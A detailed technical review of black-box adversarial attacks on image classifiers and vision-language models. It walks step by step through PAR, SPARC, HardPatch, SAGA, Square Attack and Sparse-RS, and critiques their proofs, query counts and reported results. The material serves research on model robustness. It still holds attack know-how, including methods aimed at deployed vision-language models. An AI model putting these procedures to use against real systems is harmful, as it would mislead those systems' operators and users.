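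Seven queries per region measure Sens to within 1/128. For 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, that is 1,372 queries, more than the 1,000 that Shi and colleagues allowed for a whole attack in several of their tests. The measurements would also apply only to the starting image, since removing noise from one square can change how much the others need. Shi and colleagues used binary search to draw maps of Sens, but PAR only tests whether all the noise in a region can be removed, which takes one query.

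### Removing noise square by square

PAR maintains two grids of numbers, or masks, with one entry for each square:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the original image, doubling its strength until the model misclassifies the result.
2. Divide the image into large squares. In the noise-magnitude mask, record the L2 size of the noise in each square. Set every entry of the sensitivity mask to 1.
3. Multiply the two masks entry by entry. Each product is the query value of that square.
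4. Remove all the noise from the square with the highest query value and submit the image.
5. If the label is still wrong, keep the change and set the square's noise magnitude to 0. If the original class returns, put the noise back and set the square's sensitivity entry to 0.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every query value is 0. Then halve the side of the squares, rebuild both masks and start again.

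The attack stops when it runs out of queries or has finished testing the smallest permitted squares. The printed pseudocode stops before testing the smallest size, but the reported query counts are too high for the experiments to have stopped there.

The sensitivity mask uses 0 for high sensitivity and 1 for low sensitivity or "not yet tested", which is easy to misread. It treats a square that needs 5% of its noise the same as one that needs 95%. The mask can also be wrong when the model's labels are noisy, because if the model returns the original class even once by chance, the square's noise is protected for the rest of the round.

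When the starting noise is Gaussian, the query value helps little in choosing which square to test first. Before clipping, the L2 size of the noise varies by less than 1% between squares of 56 by 56 pixels, so the order of the first tests depends mostly on clipping and chance. Later, each square has either all its starting noise or none, and the query value mainly prevents PAR from testing empty squares or repeating a failed test. In a targeted attack, the "noise" is the difference between two photographs, which can vary a lot between squares, so testing the largest differences first is more useful.

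In an example round with invented numbers, the noise in squares A, B, C and D of a 2 by 2 grid has L2 sizes of 8, 6, 5 and 3. The model misclassifies the image only while A and at least one other square are noisy, but the attacker does not know this.

| Query | Query values (A, B, C, D) | Square tested | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6, 5, 3 | A | Original class | Put the noise back |
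| 2 | 0, 6, 5, 3 | B | Wrong | Leave B clean |
| 3 | 0, 0, 5, 3 | C | Wrong | Leave C clean |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | D | Original class | Put the noise back |

Four queries reduce the total L2 size from 11.6 to 8.5. In the next round, PAR cuts each square into four and has eight noisy squares to test.

In a Sens map of the starting image, B, C and D would each have scored 0, because removing the noise from any one of them alone leaves the image misclassified. But removing it from all three brings back the original class. PAR avoids removing all three by testing each removal on the image left by the earlier ones. The order of the tests still matters because the noise in the last of the three has to stay, so testing the largest first leaves the least noise in the image.

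PAR removes noise where sensitivity is low, whereas an attack that adds noise to a clean image puts it where sensitivity is high. Ai and colleagues, for example, start with the square that changes the model's answer most when they cover it. They acknowledge that scoring squares separately misses interactions between squares, and rely on the later optimization to account for some of these interactions.

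Drift and Sens can also rank the same regions differently. Drift measures the effect of adding noise to one region while the rest of the image is clean, and Sens measures whether the attack fails without that region's noise while the rest stays noisy. If two regions can each cause the error on their own, both have a large drift and a Sens of 0.

### The argument about failed steps

Shi and colleagues support PAR with Proposition 1, which concerns steps of the Boundary Attack that fail because the original class returns. It states that, for two rectangles of equal size, undoing such a step inside only the one with lower Sens is less likely to bring back the wrong label than undoing it inside only the one with higher Sens. The regions where the misclassification depends most on the noise would then be the most likely causes of failed steps.

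This is plausible as a tendency, but the proof has serious gaps. It relies on the ratio of each pixel's change in noise to the noise already there being independent and identically distributed across pixels. The ratios are nearly independent, because scaling the random change to a fixed length links the pixels only slightly when there are 150,528 values. But they aren't identically distributed. The proof's justification is that the starting noise has the same expected size at every pixel, but the actual noise in a given image varies between pixels. A pixel with a tenth as much noise as another has ratios spread ten times as widely.

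The next step of the proof is harder to repair. It attributes the failure to a region if the ratio at one or more of its pixels crosses the region's Sens. But Sens describes what happens when all the noise in the region shrinks by the same factor, and the label may not change when only one pixel crosses that value. Sens also assumes that noise outside the region stays fixed, while a Boundary Attack step changes the whole image.

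An invented example shows that the proposition can fail. Suppose the model misclassifies an image when a score is above 0.5, and the score responds in proportion to the noise. The noise in region E adds 0 to the score because it happens to cancel out, while the noise in region F adds 1. E therefore has a Sens of 0 and F has a Sens of 0.5. Suppose also that a random change in E typically moves the score ten times as far as one in F. E will then cause most failed steps, although it has the lower Sens.

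The tendency probably holds on average, because noise that causes an error usually has more of its effect in regions where the model responds strongly. Shi and colleagues checked this by comparing two heat maps for a single image, which broadly match. PAR doesn't depend on the proposition, since it tests every removal on the model.

### What PAR achieved

Shi and colleagues tested PAR on 18 models. Eight were convolutional networks, and ten were vision transformers or hybrids of the two. They used 10,000 images each from ImageNet-21k and ILSVRC-2012, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes. On the two larger datasets, PAR's squares started at 56 pixels a side and shrank to 7.

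They compared PAR with seven label-only attacks and used it to prepare starting images for them. The seven were the Boundary Attack; CAB; Biased Boundary, which favours smooth noise; Evolutionary, which searches at a lower resolution; HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which estimate a good direction from many labels; and SurFree, which uses the geometry of the boundary without estimating its gradient. The table gives the median L2 size of the final noise on ILSVRC-2012 for ResNet-101 and a small vision transformer with 16-pixel tokens.

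| Attack | ResNet-101, alone | ResNet-101, after PAR | Transformer, alone | Transformer, after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 58.6 | – | 96.3 | – |
| PAR | 9.2 | – | 15.1 | – |
| Boundary Attack | 16.3 | 7.3 | 21.5 | 11.1 |
| Biased Boundary | 9.0 | 4.9 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| Evolutionary | 12.5 | 6.8 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 35.1 | 8.9 | 65.8 | 14.6 |
| CAB | 11.2 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 6.2 |
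| SurFree | 12.3 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 9.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 50.2 | 9.2 | 83.5 | 14.2 |

PAR alone beat most of its rivals but not Biased Boundary. It was more useful as a first stage. Starting from PAR's result cut CAB's median on the transformer by two thirds. Nearly all of the apparent gain for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT came from PAR itself, since their final medians were close to PAR's own.

PAR's advantage comes from its early queries. In a test on a small hybrid model, it removed an average of 0.673 units of L2 noise per query over 60 queries, or about 40 in total. The Boundary Attack removed an average of 0.040 per query over 950 queries, or about 38 in total. The totals are a fairer comparison than the averages, which exaggerate the difference because noise is easiest to remove at the beginning and PAR's average covers only that stage.

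The gains in the median nearly disappeared in some tests with SurFree. On Tiny-ImageNet, starting from PAR changed SurFree's median from 0.143 to 0.140 for ResNet-18 and from 0.627 to 0.629 for Inception-v3. On ImageNet-21k, the median for the small hybrid rose from 0.95 to 1.01. The mean fell in all three cases, from 2.25 to 1.91 for the hybrid, which suggests that PAR still helped on images where SurFree left a lot of noise.

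For the targeted test, Shi and colleagues started from a random image of the target class and attacked a hybrid of a 26-layer ResNet and a small transformer. The median distance from the original image was 152.3 at the start. PAR reduced it to 39.8, compared with 52.6 for the Boundary Attack, 57.8 for SurFree and 92.2 for HopSkipJump. Removing "noise" here means pasting squares of the original photograph into a photograph of something else, and the difference is still plainly visible at a distance of 39.8. These distances imply pixel values from 0 to 1, and Croce and Hein's L2 bound was only 2 on that scale.

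A few of the published numbers look wrong. On one hybrid model, six attacks that started from PAR all have a median of exactly 2.218. On another, Sign-OPT started from PAR's images and finished with a median of 15.2, although PAR's median was 13.1. An attack that keeps its best image can't make the result worse. The broad pattern appears across enough models that these errors don't change it, but small differences between rows are weak evidence.

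### Convolutional networks and transformers

PAR's premise is that regional differences are especially large in transformers. Shi and colleagues reason that cutting the image into separate tokens limits the effect of noise in any one token, so an attack needs more starting noise, much of it unnecessary. In their maps of Sens, removing noise restored the original class in only a few squares for ResNet-101, while Sens varied widely across the image for the hybrid from the targeted test.

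The maps show a difference between those attacks, but they don't isolate the effect of the architecture. Sens depends on the starting noise, whose median was 94.7 for the hybrid and 58.6 for ResNet-101. It also depends on how far the starting image is past the boundary, which varies because doubling the noise until the label changes can overshoot by a lot or hardly at all. A large overshoot gives many squares a Sens of 0 on any model.

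The attack results differ less between convolutional networks and transformers. On ILSVRC-2012, starting from PAR cut the Boundary Attack's median by 46% to 55% on the four convolutional networks and by 36% to 59% on the transformers and hybrids. An attacker can therefore remove plenty of noise by region on convolutional networks too. Not every transformer needed more starting noise, since one small transformer had a starting median of 41.6, below that of ResNet-101.

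In *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024) later tested PAR, SurFree and their own attack, AdvViT+, on 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded with an L2 change below 5. DeiT and Swin are two families of vision transformer.

| Model | PAR | SurFree | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 70% | 58% |
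| VGG-16 | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 33% | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT-Small | 17% | 60% | 72% |
| DeiT-Base | 23% | 59% | 60% |
| Swin-Tiny | 14% | 47% | 70% |
| Swin-Small | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| Swin-Base | 17% | 50% | 50% |

PAR was designed to attack transformers but did much better on the two convolutional networks, while AdvViT+ reached its highest success rate on a transformer. The choice of attack can therefore change which architecture seems more robust, and a model that resists attacks designed for convolutional networks isn't necessarily robust.

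### Later label-only attacks

Zhou and colleagues object that PAR must either keep or erase all the noise in a square. AdvViT+ instead sets a separate noise strength for each 16 by 16 square. It also changes only the nine lowest of the 256 spatial frequencies in each colour channel of a square, which reduces the search from 150,528 numbers to 5,292. An existing label-only method, Sign-OPT+, then searches for a good noise pattern within these limits.

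AdvViT+ sets the strengths without queries, giving more noise to squares whose pixel values vary more, because people are less likely to notice changes in textured areas. On DeiT-Small, Sign-OPT+ alone succeeded on 45% of images. Restricting it to low frequencies raised this to 63%, and adding the strengths raised it to 72%. Adding the strengths also raised the rate from 52% to 70% on Swin-Tiny, but left it at 60% on DeiT-Base. Information about location can therefore help even when it comes from the image alone, although the benefit varies by model.

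AdvViT+ beat PAR on all eight models, but the comparison puts PAR at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues tested it alone, while acknowledging that it works for preparing starting images. In Shi and colleagues' tests, PAR usually finished after 200 to 250 queries, and another attack used the rest of the budget.

Attacks that ignore regions have also improved. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes CGBA and its targeted version, CGBA-H, as the state of the art. CGBA estimates which way the boundary faces, uses this to choose a plane, and searches along a semicircle in that plane. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the point closest to the original image. PAR's gains as a first stage were measured with attacks published between 2017 and 2021, so they may be smaller with a newer method like CGBA.

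RayS, an attack for L-infinity limits, moves every input value up or down by the same amount and reverses the direction of one block at a time, using smaller blocks as it proceeds. Like PAR, it goes from coarse to fine, but it uses the blocks to choose directions and still changes the whole image. *GuidedRay* and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, both from 2026, build on RayS and use the same formulation.

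RayS runs a binary search to find how much noise each direction needs to fool the model. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the queries this takes by testing two directions at the same noise strength. If only one fools the model, it is the better direction. *ADBA* lowers the strength if both succeed and raises it if both fail. It uses the median of the expected boundary distances to choose the strength, and needed an average of four queries per pair. The same method could compare the Sens of two regions without measuring either exactly, and would show differences that PAR's keep-or-erase test misses.

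*GuidedRay* focuses on the start of a targeted attack. It chooses a direction by recording whether each input value in a photograph of the target class is higher or lower than in the original image. In a test on ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class at some strength, compared with 0.5% of directions taken from photographs of other classes. The full attack tries a varied set of these directions, using one query for each, and then refines one that works. It had higher success rates than five other label-only attacks at every query limit tested, from 500 to 5,000. PAR's targeted test used a single random photograph of the target class, so choosing a better starting image might have improved its result too.

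## Ranking regions and perturbing the highest first

PAR tests each region as it goes. An attacker who already has a sensitivity map can instead sort the regions by score and change them in order, starting with the highest, until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on queries or on the total size of the change.

After ranking the regions, the attacker still has to decide how much to change each one. They can change the top region fully before moving to the next, or change every region in proportion to its score. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes a softer method for attackers with white-box access. It builds an importance map from the gradient, subtracts the map's average, and rewards larger changes where the result is positive. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become +0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the attack is rewarded for shifting some of the change from the third location to the first. Without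 the subtraction, all three scores would be positive, and the attack could earn rewards by making larger changes everywhere. The method can still change any location, so a wrong score probably does less harm than it would with a strict cutoff.

### SPARC

Ho and colleagues presented SPARC in April 2026 at ESANN, a European conference on neural networks. It needs score access, and its untargeted version has four steps:

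1. Divide the image into superpixels with QuickShift, a segmentation algorithm.
2. Hide random sets of superpixels and score each one with the RISE estimator.
3. Divide an L1 budget among the superpixels in proportion to their scores. Change them in descending order, 5% of them at a time (but at least two), until the label changes.
4. If the label survives, make stronger changes to the top 5% of superpixels, within a limit on the L2 size.

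The paper defines a superpixel's importance as the fall in confidence when it is covered:

φ(S) = f_c(image) − f_c(image without S)

Here c is the original class. This is the score from an occlusion map. It can rank superpixels differently from the random masks that SPARC uses, as with the dog's face.

Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same change. If the L1 budget is B, a superpixel with weight w and n pixels gets a change of B × w / n per pixel. Ho and colleagues set B to 20 for untargeted attacks. In this invented example, the weights add up to 1:

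| Superpixel | Weight | Pixels | Share of L1 budget | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.3 | 200 | 6 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.2 | 800 | 4 | 0.005 |

A ranks higher, but B changes most per pixel because its share covers fewer pixels. The formula gives the size of the change, not whether the superpixel gets brighter or darker.

Ho and colleagues argue that spreading the change over more superpixels adds relatively little to its L2 size. If superpixels of similar size get similar changes, the L1 size grows with the number of superpixels, while the L2 size grows only with the square root of that number. This is correct, but it applies to any set of superpixels, ranked or not.

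They tested SPARC on Inception-V3 with 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. The untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of them with an average of 72 queries, including those used to make the map. The paper doesn't give the number of masks, but it can't have been more than about 70 if every image had the same number. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for RISE on ResNet-50, although their maps were finer.

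A ranking based on so few masks can only be rough. Suppose each superpixel is visible in half of 50 masks, and the confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3 between masks. The difference between the average confidence with a superpixel visible and with it hidden then has a standard error of about 0.085, so only superpixels with large effects would stand out. A rough ranking may be enough for an untargeted attack. But Ho and colleagues didn't test SPARC with its superpixels in random order, so their results don't show how much of its success comes from the ranking.

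### SPARC against its rivals

SPARC's published comparison includes these attacks:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries | Average L2 (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 74.4% | 5,762 | 8.4 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.9 |
| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 1,907 | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.0 |
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.48 |

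The comparison doesn't firmly establish SPARC's lead in queries. The rows for SimBA and EigenBA match results that Zhou, Cui and colleagues published in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020), except for SimBA's targeted success rate, which was 77.4% there. Those attacks were on a ResNet-50, not an Inception-V3. EigenBA also uses the weights of a second network, a ResNet-18, to choose its directions, which SPARC doesn't need. SPARC may well still use fewer queries in a fair test, since the drop from 383 to 72 is large, but its lead of 0.6 percentage points over SimBA in untargeted success means little.

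Ho and colleagues also compare SPARC with attacks that they class as superpixel-based. They report success rates of 87.2% for *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) and 87.5% for *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022). *Saliency Attack* actually searches square blocks, and in its original tests each pixel value could change by at most 0.05. SPARC instead limits the L1 and L2 sizes of the perturbation, which may explain part of the difference between its success rate and that of *Saliency Attack*.

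For targeted attacks, BABIES-DCT succeeded far more often than SPARC, but its average L2 change was about 25 times as large. Tran, Lu and Zhang explain in *Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses* that their attack soon reaches the maximum distance they allow and then keeps searching at that distance. That maximum was 12 for targeted attacks on ImageNet, so the average doesn't show how small a change the attack needs. They also allowed 50,000 queries, while SPARC stopped at 20,000, and neither paper tests the two attacks under the same limits. BABIES-DCT adds smooth waves across the whole picture, which are visible in some images, especially on light backgrounds.

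SPARC's targeted attack had an average L2 change of 0.482, while its untargeted attack averaged 2.622. This is puzzling because a targeted success also removes the original label, so on the images where the targeted attack worked, a much smaller change was enough for an untargeted success too. The untargeted attack may be changing images far more than it needs to, or the two averages may be on different scales. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

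The importance formula may also limit the success of targeted attacks, because it measures support for the original class. SPARC creates candidate changes by subtracting the original image from photographs of the target class, and also tries the reverse of each difference. But it chooses locations where the original class is sensitive. The same masked images could also produce a map for the target class, but Ho and colleagues didn't test one.

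### HardPatch

Ai and colleagues adapted the two-stage attack to vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and reply in text. Their attack, HardPatch, appeared in November 2026 and needs only label-only access. It works as follows:

1. Submit the clean image and record the answer.
2. Divide the image into 49 regions, set one region's pixels to zero, and record the new answer. Repeat for every region.
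3. Turn the answers into vectors with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A region's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its answer and the clean one.
4. Replace the highest-scoring region with random noise and optimize the noise.
5. If the attack hasn't succeeded, keep that noise and move on to the next region, up to a maximum of four.

HardPatch optimizes the noise in each region with 100 updates. For each update, it tries 200 small random changes to the noise, averages those that move the answer's meaning in the wanted direction, and moves the noise a fixed distance in the averaged direction. A targeted attack succeeds when the answer's similarity to the attacker's chosen text exceeds 0.8, and an untargeted attack when its similarity to the clean answer falls below 0.6.

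Measuring the meaning of the text gives the attacker a graded score, whereas a classifier's label can only be the same or different. This works best with long answers, because covering most regions may not change a one-word answer, and all those regions would then tie at zero.

The size of the final change is unclear. Ai and colleagues describe replacing the region with noise, but this would normally exceed the limit of 16/255 per pixel that they set in most experiments.

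To test the ranking, they ran the targeted attack on regions in random order and in descending order of score. The table gives the average similarity between the answer and the target text, "Unknown", for classification questions about MS-COCO images.

| Model | Clean image | Random order | Descending order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.409 | 0.714 | 0.862 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.438 | 0.696 | 0.849 |
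| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.385 | 0.729 | 0.875 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.473 | 0.688 | 0.839 |

The ranking clearly helps. In all twelve combinations of four models and three kinds of task, descending order beat random order by 0.128 to 0.153 and raised the average above the success threshold of 0.8. But similarity starts well above zero on the clean image, and random order achieves 59% to 70% of the total gain in the table. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from the optimized noise, even in randomly chosen regions, although a random choice of four regions out of 49 misses all of the top four about 70% of the time.

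In a control experiment, Ai and colleagues masked regions without adding noise. For BLIP-2, masking alone lowered the average similarity to the clean answer from 1 to 0.928, while masking and noise together lowered it to 0.557. In the targeted attack, masking raised the similarity to the target text from 0.431 to 0.463, and adding noise raised it to 0.841. HardPatch's effect therefore doesn't come only from hiding the object. The control also shows that the map has to rank regions by small changes in the answer, which could easily get lost if the model words its answers differently each time.

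### What HardPatch really costs

Ai and colleagues report 150 queries for HardPatch in one comparison and "100–300 forward passes" in another. These numbers don't fit the attack's stated settings:

| Stage | Queries |
|---|---|
| Clean image and 49 regions | 50 |
| One update of the noise | 200 |
| 100 updates in one region | 20,000 |
| Whole attack, one region | 20,050 |
| Whole attack, four regions | 80,050 |

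Stopping early can't explain the gap. In the published algorithm, the attack checks for success only after finishing all 100 updates in a region. Even if it stopped after one update, it would need 250 queries, more than the reported 150.

The paper may count each batch of 200 noisy images as a single pass. One region would then take 1 + 49 + 100 = 150 passes, exactly the reported number. However, the paper's cost table specifies a batch size of one, and a service that charges per image would still charge for about 20,000 images.

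The reported running times don't show how many queries HardPatch makes. One pass through a model reportedly takes about 0.1 seconds, so 150 passes would take 15 seconds and 20,050 would take 33 minutes. Another table gives 2.4 minutes for the whole attack, which matches neither. The claim that HardPatch needs fewer queries than its rivals is therefore unsupported until someone counts the images it submits.

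The higher query count strengthens the case for building a map. If the attack uses 20,050 queries, the map accounts for a quarter of one percent of them, which is a small share given the gain over random order. If the attack uses 150, the map accounts for a third.

### Taking the region from another model

HardPatch does not compare its ordering with a simple rule such as "start with the main object". Such a rule might also beat random order, and it would need no queries to the model under attack.

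Saliency Attack used this kind of rule in 2022. Dai and colleagues ran a separate network that finds the most noticeable object in a picture, and allowed changes only where the network's score was at least 0.1. This network needs only the image, so choosing the area requires no queries to the classifier. But it was trained to find what stands out to people, and the classifier may rely on something else, such as the water behind a boat. If the mask excludes the water, the attack can't change it.

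Inside the permitted area, Saliency Attack does query the victim, measuring how the logit margin changes when it raises or lowers all the values in each block of 16 by 16 pixels. It starts with the most influential block, splits it into smaller ones, and reverses the change in each to see whether the margin improves further. When no smaller block helps, it moves to the next-best larger one. For a 256 by 256 image, testing every first-level block in both directions takes 512 queries. Limiting the attack to about 35% of the image, the average area changed by the paper's other masked attacks, reduces that to roughly 180.

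Dai and colleagues compared three search areas on 1,000 images, using Inception-V3:

| Search area | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Salient object | 93.6% | 1,958 |
| Whole image | 95.5% | 2,563 |
| Everything except the salient object | 78.2% | 3,128 |

The mask cut the number of queries by 24% and lowered the success rate by 1.9 percentage points. It also made the changes harder to see. The saving is modest because the attack can find the object without the mask. Searching the whole image often produced the same or nearly the same perturbation as searching only the object. The background was less useful, but attacks confined to it still succeeded on more than three quarters of the images.

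How an attack searches within a region can matter more than which region it chooses. When Dai and colleagues replaced their splitting search with a simpler greedy search in the same salient area, the attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 56.0%.

Other borrowed maps also beat random placement. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* used a segmentation model to position adversarial patches, which raised attack success by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions on five networks. HardPatch's advantage over random order therefore doesn't prove that an attacker must query the victim model to find good locations.

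*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack, SAGA, that ranks regions by attention and perturbs them in order. The attention map comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with public weights, and measures how strongly that model draws on each part of the image as it generates text. SAGA selects 30 areas, starting with those that get the most attention and gradually extending to the whole image. It spends ten steps on each area, using gradients from other public models, and never queries the model under attack.

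On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, SAGA succeeded on 35% of images, compared with 25% for the best rival. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the rates were 12% and 9%. With the same schedule, perturbing high-attention areas worked better than perturbing random or low-attention ones. A ranking from one model can therefore help in attacking another, but the low success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna shows that choosing better locations doesn't make up for a perturbation that transfers badly.

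### Regions that matter only together

Evidence shared between regions, as in the dog's face, can also send a ranked attack to the wrong places. Suppose a picture shows two bananas in a bowl on a table, and the classifier needs to see only one of them. These are invented probabilities for "banana":

| Covered | Probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | – |
| Left banana | 0.95 | 0 |
| Right banana | 0.95 | 0 |
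| Bowl | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Table | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Bowl and table | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Both bananas | 0.10 | 0.85 |

An attacker who can cover two regions and follows the ranking will cover the bowl and the table, which lowers the probability by 0.06. Covering the two bananas would lower it by 0.85, but they rank last. The interaction between two regions is the drop from covering both, minus the sum of the drops from covering each alone. It is 0.85 for the bananas and 0 for the bowl and table.

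Interactions can also be negative. If a classifier recognizes a bicycle only when both wheels are visible, covering either wheel might lower the probability by 0.8, and covering both would also lower it by 0.8. The map ranks the two wheels highest, but an attacker who covers one gains nothing by covering the other.

Redundant regions exist in real images. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided ImageNet pictures into 49 squares, the same grid HardPatch uses, and searched for minimal sets of squares that gave a VGG network at least 90% of its confidence in the full picture. About 80% of images had such a set with ten squares or fewer. Some images had two or more sets with no squares in common, so covering any one square would leave at least one set intact.

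It is unclear how common this is. One of their tables implies that about 18% of images had at least two separate sets, but another conflicts with this, giving an average of 1.87 sets per image and two as the most common number. Their search also started from the squares that an attention map ranked highest, so it could have missed other sets. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports the same pattern in a few images, where a small area was enough for the network to recognize the object but removing that area didn't lower its confidence.

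One remedy is to average a region's effect over many combinations of other regions, as random masks do. The Shapley value, from game theory, is an exact version of this average, taking the extra fall from covering a region over every order in which the attacker could cover all the regions. Each banana gets 0.425 and rises to the top of the ranking. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses Shapley values to measure how parts of a perturbation work separately and together, because a gradient describes a pixel's effect in only one context. An exact calculation for 49 regions could require testing all 2^49 combinations, about 560 trillion, so attackers would have to estimate the values from a sample.

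Even exact averages can give a poor attack order. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that a region with a high average contribution may be redundant once another has been perturbed. Each bicycle wheel has a Shapley value of 0.4, so both rank near the top even though the attacker needs to perturb only one.

Ai and colleagues say that testing combinations of regions would take too many queries, so they rely on HardPatch's later optimization to capture interactions. This helps, because the noise in the first region is already in place when HardPatch optimizes the second, and the model's outputs reflect their joint effect. But the optimization works only with regions that the ranking has selected, so HardPatch never reaches the two bananas if they are at the bottom of the list.

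The number of queries is also not a strong objection to testing regions in pairs. Testing every pair of 49 regions takes 1,176 queries, about 6% of what HardPatch's settings require for optimizing a single region. Larger groups soon require far more, with 18,424 sets of three and 211,876 sets of four.

Redundancy is probably less of a problem for targeted attacks. They can succeed by adding a strong pattern for the target class, even if both bananas remain visible, because they don't have to remove all the evidence for the original class. This may be one reason HardPatch made so much progress in random regions.

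Another option is to measure the map again after each change. For HardPatch, scoring the remaining regions before each of its four choices would take 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 = 190 probes. This would solve the bicycle problem, since the second wheel's score drops to zero once the first is covered, but not the banana problem, because neither banana would be chosen first.

Kwak and colleagues found that updating SAGA's attention map during the attack took much more computation than using the original map throughout, with about the same success rate. They explain this with the softmax function, which makes attention weights add up to 1. If the top region's share falls from 40% to 10% and the raw scores elsewhere stay the same, every other region's share grows by half and their order doesn't change. In their measurements, regions with more attention at the start tended to gain more, but the correlation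 was only 0.41. The result may not hold for maps made by covering regions, where damaging one banana can move the other from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

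## Attacks that search for locations without a prior map

Building a sensitivity map for a grid of 196 squares takes at least 197 queries before the attack has changed anything. An attacker who skips the map can use every query to try a change they might keep, so each query tests a location and may also end the attack.

### Random search

Random search makes a random change to the current image, submits the result, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, applied this to classifiers with score access. Their loss is the untargeted margin. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attack works as follows:

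1. Shift every pixel up or down by ε, in vertical stripes one pixel wide with random signs.
2. Pick a square at a uniformly random position and a random sign for each colour.
3. Shift the whole square by ε in those directions and submit the image.
4. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2, shrinking the squares on a fixed schedule.

With ε = 0.05, Square Attack fooled a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet images in one test. It needed 73 queries on average and a median of 11, so it usually finished before an attacker could have completed even the map that needs the fewest queries. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square raised the average to 339 queries. On a VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough to fool it.

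These results provide little evidence about choosing locations, because an L-infinity limit lets the attack change every pixel. The L2 version, which does have to choose, picks two random windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed allowance in the other. With an L2 limit of 5, it needed 616 queries on average on the same network. That limit is also much tighter overall, since a shift of 0.05 at every value has an L2 size of about 19, so the extra queries can't be attributed to finding locations alone.

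SPARC's reported average on Inception-V3 is 72 queries, compared with Square Attack's 197 under the L-infinity limit and 1,100 under the L2 limit on the same architecture. This favours using a map, but the attacks also differ in almost every other way.

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) modified Square Attack by training two controllers on other models, one to choose each square's size and the other its colour. The attack still picks each square's position uniformly at random.

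### Choosing a few pixels

Location matters more when the attacker can change only a few pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) starts with k random pixels set to random extreme colours. At each step the attack restores some of them, changes the same number of new ones, and keeps the swap if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as it proceeds.

They compared this with two attacks, CornerSearch and JSMA-CE, that rank pixels by measurements on the clean image. CornerSearch tests every pixel in eight colours. JSMA-CE estimates each pixel's influence by adding noise to the whole image. After every ten queries, it sets the k pixels with the highest estimates to extreme colours and checks the label. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each network misclassified when the attacks could change 50 pixels, including images it misclassified before the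 attack.

| Attack | Query limit | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| JSMA-CE, estimated influence | 10,000 | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Sparse-RS beat CornerSearch with a sixtieth of the queries. The comparison isn't quite even, because CornerSearch aims for the fewest pixels and ran on 100 images instead of 500. CornerSearch also draws each combination of pixels from scratch, while Sparse-RS builds on the best one so far. The gap may therefore come as much from how the attacks combine pixels as from how they find them.

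JSMA-CE did slightly worse with exact gradients, at 42.6% and 39.6%, so a noisy map doesn't fully explain its poor results either. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but these attacks make the largest changes possible.

Croce and colleagues also calculate when random search should beat measuring everything. They assume a linear model, in which each pixel value has a fixed effect on the score. There are d values, the attacker may change k of them, and any k among the best m will do. If the current set already contains i good values, a single swap adds another with probability

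((k − i) / k) × ((m − i) / (d − k))

The first factor is the chance of dropping a bad value, and the second is the chance of picking a good one. Adding up the expected waits gives the expected number of queries:

E = (d − k) × k × Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), for i from 0 to k − 1

Measuring each value separately takes d + 1 queries and gives an exact ranking. The same formula can also describe an attacker who chooses squares on a grid:

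| Choices (d) | Number to pick (k) | Good enough (m) | Random search | Measuring each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 values | 150 | best 10,000 | about 12,800 | 150,529 |
| 150,528 values | 150 | best 1,000 | about 144,000 | 150,529 |
| 196 squares | 10 | best 40 | 164 | 197 |
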